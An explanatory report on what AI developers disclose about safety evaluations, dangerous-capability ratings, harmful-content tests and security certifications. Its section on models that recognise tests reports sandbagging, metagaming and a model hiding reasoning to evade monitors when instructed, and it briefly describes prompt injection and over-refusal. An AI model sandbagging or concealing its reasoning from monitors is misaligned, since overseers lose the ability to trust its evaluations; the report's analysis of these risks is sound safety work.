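# What AI developers disclose about safety evaluations, bug bounties and security certifications

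## What do AI developers publish about safety and security?

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish several kinds of document about the safety of their models and the security of their customers' data. The best known is the system card, which a developer releases with a new model to report test results, known limits and safeguards. Developers also publish safety frameworks, risk reports and the rules of their bug bounties, and many keep a web page called a trust centre, where business customers can find security certificates. Company staff write most of this material about their own products. The main exception is the certificates, which outside auditors issue.

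These documents support three different claims, which readers easily confuse. A system card is mostly evidence that a model behaves safely, for instance that it refuses to help build a weapon and does not lie to users. Frameworks and risk reports help show whether the company manages risk well, such as by testing models before release or protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Certificates mostly address whether customers' data are secure, including files a hospital might send to a chatbot. Good evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. For example, an auditor may find no problems with a company's data storage even if its chatbot tells users how to make nerve gas.

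*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for the strongest public model of late 2026, covers safety and alignment in one section and data privacy in another. Some flaws involve both. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. If the model then sends the user's files to the attacker, it has misbehaved and customer data has leaked.

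### The documents

A **system card** (some developers call it a model card) describes what a model can do, how it behaves, and why the company judged it fit to release. Developers normally publish it on the day they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, 2026, the day GPT-6.2 Astra went public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas: catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, everyday harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent with tools, alignment (whether it does what its developers and users intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Google publishes similar material in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

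A **safety framework** is a standing policy that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them, so it should exist before the model does. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. When Anthropic treats a model as having crossed this threshold, it applies protections that include real-time filters, a bug bounty and security against theft of the model's weights.

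In the system card, a developer then applies the thresholds to a particular model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card, quotes OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) as rating its newest flagship "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. Readers need to look up the thresholds in the framework to understand these ratings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for places where the law now requires one, including California and the European Union.

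A **risk report** covers all of a developer's models at one point in time and gives the developer's case for how large their combined risk is. Anthropic published one in August 2026, describing its models and conduct as of July 15. When it releases a new model, it explains in that model's card whether the model changes the latest risk report's conclusions, rather than writing a new report. In its September card, for example, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low rather than very low" and referred readers to the August report for the reasoning. Companies also describe their risk management in occasional posts. OpenAI published one, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, 2026, with sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and responding to incidents.

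**Bug bounty rules** are a developer's written offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. They are not tied to any release. Researchers read them to learn which flaws count, what the company pays, and whether it offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. The flaws need not be software bugs. Anthropic, for example, lists its bounty among the defences against biological misuse.

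A **trust centre** collects documents for business customers, the most important of which come from outside the company. An accountant writes a SOC 2 report on the company's controls over customer data, either at one date (Type I) or over a period (Type II). Certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, the one for managing AI. Auditors issue these documents on their own schedule, regardless of when models are released. The documents help a customer decide whether to trust the company with confidential material. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how the company manages AI, so it bears more on the second claim than the third.

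### From a two-page card to a 319-page one

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model should come with a short standard record. Its nine headings covered basic facts about the model, its intended uses, factors that might change its performance (such as who appears in a photograph), the performance measures, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and remaining warnings and advice. The card was meant to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Mitchell and colleagues included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

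Fairness was the central aim of model cards. A developer was to report performance separately for different cultural, demographic or phenotypic groups, and for combinations of them, so that a good average could not hide poor results for some people. Mitchell and colleagues also reasoned that if every developer filled in the same headings, potential users could compare models before choosing one. However, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that model cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect.

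*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written by five engineers at the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so describing the model alone is too narrow. The paper compares a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. Meta's 22 original system cards explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card" for long technical reports on a new model's tests, while Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that adopters cannot easily compare products without a standard structure, although comparison was one of the main aims of the original proposal.

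The documents have meanwhile grown much longer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and a regular reader of such cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. The September card's contents list shows 49 pages on alignment, 40 on general capabilities and 27 on model welfare. Its closest equivalent to the 2018 proposal's analysis by group is a seven-page section on political bias, social bias and elections. The focus has shifted because models can now help people attack computer networks, which a smile detector could not do. Going by the section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card for Fable 5.2 keeps the same opening chapters in the same order, which makes successive Anthropic models fairly easy to compare.

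### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation* is a test with set tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons. In *red teaming*, people or other AI models act as attackers and look for failures, usually with more freedom than a fixed test allows. For example, Anthropic's outside experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist).

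A *safeguard* is anything that keeps a model from doing harm. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and can block them. They limit who can use the model and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give a response its safeguards should block.

Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores the same as one that can't answer it. Developers therefore test a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training that they don't release to the public. For the September card, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in much of its biological testing and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. A released product may refuse every weapons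 request even though its helpful-only version scores high on a weapons test, so a perfect refusal record doesn't show what the model could do if somebody got past the safeguards.

None of these methods can prove a model safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

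### Who reads these documents

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should decide whom a report is for before writing it. Investors want to know about risks to the company's finances, governments about effects on society and the economy, civil society groups about effects on people's rights, and AI researchers about whatever helps them make models safer. Some care about the model, some about the whole system around it, and others about the corporation, so no single report can serve them all. Both writers have a stake in this, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Still, the argument holds up well when one considers what particular readers would do with a system card.

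A customer's security team deciding whether staff may paste contracts into a chatbot needs the SOC 2 report and some idea of how the product resists prompt injection. Capability scores don't help with that decision. A researcher wants the test questions, settings and grading rules. A regulator needs to know whether the company followed its own framework and who inside it is accountable for the decision to release, which is closer to what a risk report covers. Rival developers use one another's cards as data. Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' published results or from public leaderboards, so an error or a flattering choice of settings in one company's card can be repeated in another's.

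OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a short version of the GPT-6 Astra card for journalists, with seven numbered points. It includes bad news, notably that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But most of the points are comparisons without numbers. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers must go to the full card to find out how much more robust it is and on what test. The seventh point, that Astra is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios, also has no figure.

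Allison-Hope and Wallace, who come from sustainability reporting, also say that good disclosures are comparable, consistent, timely, clear and accurate. They don't list outside verification, which matters a great deal for safety claims because the company making the claim usually designed, ran and graded the test.

### Five checks, applied to one sentence

Readers can assess almost any disclosure by checking whether the claim is published, specified, comparable, repeatable and independently verified. These five checks would apply, for example, to a company's claim that "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests".

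A claim counts as **published** if anyone can read it in a dated document that the company stands behind. A slide in a sales meeting does not count. Some documents qualify only partly, such as Anthropic's August risk report, whose public copy has redactions. The date matters because companies revise their documents. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name.

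The sentence doesn't specify which requests the company used, how many there were, what form they took, or who judged the answers. If there were 100 requests, a score of 99% is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of about 94.6% to 99.8%. With 10,000 requests, the range shrinks to roughly 98.8% to 99.2%. It also matters whether the harmful request came in a single message or at the end of a long conversation, and whether the model had the instructions that the company's own app adds. In Anthropic's September tests, those instructions improved the handling of harmful requests.

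Readers of a safety evaluation need to know, above all, which safeguards were on, because "the model refuses" can describe very different results. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio asked for help evading biological screening from versions of one model that differed only in their safeguards. The model refused every request with the full production safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the outer classifiers off.

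Safety scores from different companies are hard to compare. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests could well be safer than one with a higher score if its test used harder requests. Over-refusal, or refusing acceptable requests, also matters, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Even one company's scores can shift when it changes a test. Anthropic's update to a virology test reversed the order of two of its models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right.

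To repeat the test, an outsider needs the requests, the grading rules and access to the same version of the model. Developers have some good reasons to withhold these. Later models may learn a published list of harmful requests in training and pass without being any safer, and helpful-only models could be misused if released. But without this material, readers can't check the 99% figure themselves.

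For a result to be **independently verified**, someone outside the company should have run the test or checked the results, with enough access and time to find a problem. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. When it told OpenAI about the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on that test. SecureBio published its own account on December 2. Most figures in a system card get much less outside checking than this. Anthropic also uses outside evaluators, but it ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house.

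## What do system cards say about dangerous capabilities and misalignment?

A rating such as "High" for biology depends on several decisions by the developer: which threat to worry about, which tests to use, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to draw out its capabilities, whom to compare it with, and what score would be alarming. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes these decisions for biology in enough detail that an outsider can follow most of them. Its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same biology rating, divides its tests in the same way.

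### One biology rating, step by step

OpenAI's High level concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert trying to make a new one. A novice with good written instructions could still fail in the laboratory, so the High tests mostly measure whether the model can find and fix mistakes in lab work. An expert designing something new needs to know which changes to a virus or protein will work, so the Critical tests measure whether the model can predict the results of experiments. OpenAI uses fairly harmless stand-ins in these tests, such as a virus that infects bacteria.

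| Level | Task | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology: pick every true statement about a lab problem | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High | ProtocolQA: fix errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High | Tacit knowledge: answer questions that need hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High | TroubleshootingBench: fix errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
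| Critical | Predict how well altered viral shells package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Critical | Predict how mutations change a human protein, SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predict how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predict the next mutations in a virus and its bacterial host's DNA | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets count every refused or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's 63.3% equals 38 right answers out of 60, and the 90% adds the 16 questions that it refused or only partly answered. Leaving out those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Whether Astra scores below or above the experts therefore depends on how one treats the refusals. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of Astra for OpenAI, leaves out refused questions. That is probably one reason why its virology score for Astra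 was 57.8% and OpenAI's was 63.1%, although both figures include a correction for refusals.

OpenAI also ran the Critical tests on a helpful-only version of the model, with the refusals removed, because it trains its models to refuse much of this work. On the SHP2 test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35, below the ordinary version's 0.40, so a helpful-only score isn't a reliable upper bound on what the released model could do. OpenAI reports whichever score is better.

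Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities, also affects these numbers. In the viral-shell test, OpenAI gave the model 5,000 labelled examples, a Python environment and web search. For the mutation test, it added specialised biology models that Astra could run as tools. Scores also depend on how long a model reasons. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort but runs safety tests, such as those for forbidden content, at the lowest settings it offers, because most people use those. A card that reports both kinds of test may therefore include scores from the same model reasoning for very different lengths of time.

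OpenAI bases the High thresholds on human experts' performance. On three of the four tests, the threshold is the experts' 80th percentile, a score that only about one expert in five exceeds. TroubleshootingBench had 12 experts, so two or three people largely determined its threshold. On the tacit-knowledge test, the 80% threshold is instead the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

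OpenAI set three of the Critical thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for all three it acknowledges that choosing a number "is difficult". For the viral shells, it relied on expert guidance, and it reports that a freely available protein model scores 0.288. None of the thresholds is based on a human score. Astra is clearly below the level that OpenAI and the experts found worrying, but nobody has shown that danger starts at that level.

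OpenAI also retired a protein-binding test, partly because some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had only one right answer. Astra scored zero on the test. Picking one of the five candidates at random should give the right answer about a fifth of the time, so the zero may reflect a problem with the format or scoring as much as weak biology skills.

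Astra beat two of the four High thresholds without correction and a third after correction for refusals, but missed the one for ProtocolQA. It missed all four Critical thresholds. OpenAI calls the thresholds indicative, so crossing one does not by itself determine the rating. OpenAI can also give a High rating on much less evidence. In 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

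The newest card adds tests but doesn't make the rating much easier to check. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished data prevents the model from remembering the answers, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. In the other two tests, the model tries to invent new methods in computational biology, and plans and carries out simulated lab work on harmless organisms. SecureBio scored GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on its virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but found lower scores on two other biology tests and saw no distinct step change in biological capability.

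### Human uplift trials

The High threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, but all eight tests measure the model alone. A model can outscore virologists on written questions without making a beginner competent in a laboratory. SecureBio found a similar limitation in its test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and couldn't tell whether it would work in practice.

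A human uplift trial measures more directly how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Researchers have some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search, often assigning them at random, and then compare the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions a controlled trial that Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models on AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons. The paper considers such trials valuable but warns that their value may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinise the methods.

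Trials like this are hard to fit into a release schedule. SecureBio had 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra. Recruiting novices and watching them work in a laboratory would take much longer, and the developer might have a stronger model before the results came in. A trial that finds no effect is also hard to interpret, because it may have had too few participants to detect one, or the volunteers may have used the model less skilfully than a determined attacker would.

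### When models outgrow their tests

Some cybersecurity tests have become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Even at its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It also retired two older tests because they were saturated.

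A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No benchmark score corresponds to this definition, so OpenAI's security staff tested Astra on real software in a lab, supervising it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The staff then found that the browser copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It also wrote a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

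Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI believes Astra meets the Critical threshold. It had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be, and it chose the more cautious rating.

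Ratings for AI self-improvement also depend on a changing set of tests. OpenAI dropped one older test after finding that some of its questions could not be solved under test conditions, which would have lowered every model's score. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which OpenAI judged below its High threshold. By November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

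Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with a stronger one. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concludes that the model is below its threshold for automating AI research because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is a sensible way to save effort on a weaker model, provided the assessment of the stronger one was right. It works less well for alignment, since a less capable model can behave worse. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

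These comparisons also make one card depend on another. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on its earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, though it also reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic has since raised its overall estimate to low, which someone who reads only the July card would miss. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the November card for Fable 5.2 again presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment.

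### How developers compare

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies, with evidence collected up to June 3. The index's grading sheets show detailed tests of biology, cybersecurity, AI research and misalignment for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. They show a few benchmarks for xAI's Grok 4.1 and little or nothing for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3.

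The index's seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. They failed Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The grade covers six things, including dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and human uplift trials. The institute put OpenAI slightly ahead for its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers, and praised Anthropic's elicitation in tests of scheming and autonomous research.

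Counting tests understates the gap between the leading companies and the rest. The Future of Life Institute found no test data from xAI on AI research, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had not published a safety framework. A company without one can publish a high biology score without telling readers what it would do in response. However, the institute credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers did.

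Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then, and some of the rules have changed. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Differences between Anthropic's verdicts from before and after that report may therefore reflect a change in the model or in the threshold.

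Comparisons between companies are harder still, even when the tests have the same names. In its September card, Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses. But OpenAI had slightly changed how it ran and scored ExploitBench, which raised scores a little, and it used a newer version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline. Unless Anthropic did the same, a small difference between the two companies' scores means little.

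Product names can also mislead. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that its two newest products are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Tests run without safeguards therefore measure what both products could do, but an ordinary Fable user should get much less help in those two areas.

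### Standards for reporting the tests

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to make results like these easier to assess. It is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, and its eight authors include staff from SecureBio and the evaluation group METR. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. The standard consists of questions under six headings:

- **Threat relevance:** which threat the test concerns, what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
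- **Test construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the authors checked their quality, and whether people or a model graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to get the best performance.
- **Model performance:** typical and best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
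- **Baseline:** who the human experts were and how they took the test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for future models, how much time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

The biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card would do well on some of these. OpenAI gives the number of questions for ProtocolQA, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, and the number of experts for two of them. But it doesn't say who or what graded the model's short answers on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, and it gives their scores to two decimal places without the number of runs. The tacit-knowledge test has only 60 questions, so its 63.3% score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the decimals mean very little.

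ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, shows why these details matter. The original is multiple-choice, but since its o3 model OpenAI has used a version with 108 of the questions made open-ended. Scores on that version aren't comparable with published scores on the original. McCaslin and colleagues cite the change as one that could improve a test, but that outsiders can understand only if the developer documents it well.

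STREAM assesses how well a card reports a test, not the quality of the test itself, so a card could meet every criterion while describing a poor test. Some details could help an attacker, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. They illustrate the scoring with a stylised example instead of a real company's card.

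Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, they record details such as how much computing power and data the evaluators had and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. A reader would learn from a STREAM report that a model scored 48% on 156 questions, and an audit card would help them judge whether the testers had the resources to get a better score out of it.

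### Models that may recognise a test

Developers also test for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around a restriction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card devotes about 50 pages to alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, according to its contents list. Some tests check whether the model respects warnings, or whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. In another, OpenAI gave Astra a honeypot, a planted opportunity to break the rules, while the model was struggling with hard hacking problems.

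A model may score well on such a test because it behaves well in general, or because it noticed it was being tested. Biology tests have less of this problem, since a model can't get the right answers just by realising it is being tested. It could still deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look less dangerous than it is.

OpenAI looks for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model *metagaming*. *Oversight gaming* is the worse case, where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. A model that remarks that a task looks artificial is metagaming, but its result may still be valid. OpenAI later rewrote this part of the card to stress that it counts only metagaming in the written reasoning.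 It also removed a chart comparing metrics, to reduce confusion.

That restriction matters more as models get better at controlling what they write. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without their monitors detecting it. Fewer recorded instances of metagaming could therefore mean that a model thinks less about its graders, or that it writes down fewer of those thoughts.

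Several findings limit what can be concluded from this. OpenAI mostly saw Astra evade its monitors when researchers had instructed it to, and it found no evidence of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. Its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is probably better evidence than a honeypot, but it depends on the monitor catching misbehaviour, and a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

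Anthropic's August risk report has a similar weak point. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not detected is "very unlikely", based on four narrower claims. Two draw on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, one on how it trained the current models, and one on its alignment tests. Separately, each claim supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

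Anthropic attributed its higher risk estimate to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to a low score on an alignment test.

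## Which harmful content is tested, and what do the scores mean?

System cards also report how models respond to more common harmful requests, such as a question about hiding an eating disorder or a request to invent supporters for a political campaign. These tests measure whether a model complies with such requests, while the biology and hacking tests mostly measure what it can do.

The main test in Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas, with prompts in English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, French and Korean. OpenAI built the main test in its GPT-6 Astra card from difficult conversations in real use. Both companies add narrower tests for particular harms or users.

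| Test | Harms covered | Languages | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmful requests | 16 areas, including illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence | Seven | One message |
| Anthropic: simulated users | Several areas, including self-harm, child safety, extremism, biological weapons, surveillance and influence operations | Not stated | Long conversation |
| Anthropic: elections | Election-related misuse | Not stated | Both |
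| Anthropic: agents | Malware, surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse | Not stated | Tasks with tools |
| OpenAI: Production Benchmarks | Several safety categories | Not stated | Conversations modelled on real use |
| OpenAI: higher-risk conversations | Self-harm and violence | Not stated | Long conversation |
| OpenAI: users under 18 | Sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, gore, self-harm | Not stated | Examples from real use |
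| OpenAI: images | Hate and other forbidden content | Not stated | Text with images |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two other models in the GPT-6 family, also lists a mental-health test with simulated adversarial users and a test on cases that real users flagged.

The most obvious gap is language. Only one test in the table names its languages, and Spanish and Portuguese are not among the seven. Anthropic combines all seven into one score, which could hide large differences between them. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests. If each language had equally many prompts, the model could, in the extreme case, have failed about 37% of the time in one language and never in the other six.

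Scores for single categories are also incomplete. Anthropic gives separate figures for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections, but not for illegal drugs, although that category explains most of why Fable 5.1 scored lower than Claude Opus 5. For long conversations about disordered eating, it publishes its experts' observations but no score. The experts found, for example, that Fable 5.1 commented more readily than before on a user's health from a picture of their body.

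Documentation is much thinner for many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 376. Only 256 mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and 183 mentioned harmful bias. These are keyword counts, so a model may not have been tested for a risk that its documentation mentions. Developers often just warned that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested it. More popular models did not have better documentation.

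### How developers produce a score

A developer writes a set of prompts, or adapts them from real conversations, and decides which ones its policy forbids the model to help with. The model answers each prompt. A grader, usually another AI model, compares the answers with the policy, and the developer calculates the share that pass. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* describes an automatic grader that checks whether an answer is unsafe and whether the model refused something it should have helped with.

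Those two checks produce two rates. The **violation rate** is the share of test requests that the model answers in a way the policy forbids. The **over-refusal rate** is the share of acceptable requests that the model refuses. Many developers publish the percentage of safe answers instead, which is 100% minus the violation rate. Fable 5.1's score of 94.67% therefore corresponds to a violation rate of 5.33%.

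The violation rate depends heavily on how strict the grader is. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, to catch more kinds of failure. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to say how much of a drug to inject but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic flags such answers for their procedural detail, even though many discourage drug use. A harm-reduction charity might consider the same answer good advice, and a developer that graded by that standard would report a lower violation rate for the same model.

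Long conversations need a more elaborate set-up. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the person's goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 are much worse than its single-message scores:

| Area | One message, API | Conversation, API | Conversation, claude.ai |
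|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% | 94% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% | 88% |

Other companies use the API to build the model into their products. Anthropic tested the model through the API without a system prompt, while its own app, claude.ai, adds one with safety instructions. The middle column is the relevant one for a company that builds a support chatbot on the API without such instructions, although Anthropic also applies other safeguards in production.

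Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule. If a model had an independent 95% chance of handling each turn correctly, it would get through a ten-turn conversation without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The rest of the drop probably reflects real weaknesses. Anthropic's reviewers saw Fable 5.1 help before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relax a limit it had set.

The main weakness Anthropic's experts describe is that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, within replies that discouraged it and directed the user to human help. The 60% score doesn't mean that the model gave self-harm instructions in the other 40% of conversations. The margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, about what one would expect from 50 conversations. Claude Mythos 5 scored 54% on the same test, so there is little evidence that the newer model is better.

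### Why one rate misleads without the other

Anthropic's test of coding agents shows the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with acceptable ones. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 acceptable ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the acceptable ones. Fable 5.1 refused more of the malicious requests (90.3%) but helped with fewer of the acceptable ones (98.4%).

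The better result depends on how common malicious requests are and how much damage they do. Suppose people made a million requests like these, and one in 1,000 was malicious. Going by these scores, switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would prevent about 67 harmful responses but leave about 13,000 more legitimate requests without help. The switch could be worthwhile if the 67 responses included something like a destructive computer worm, but might not be if they were mostly crude scripts available elsewhere.

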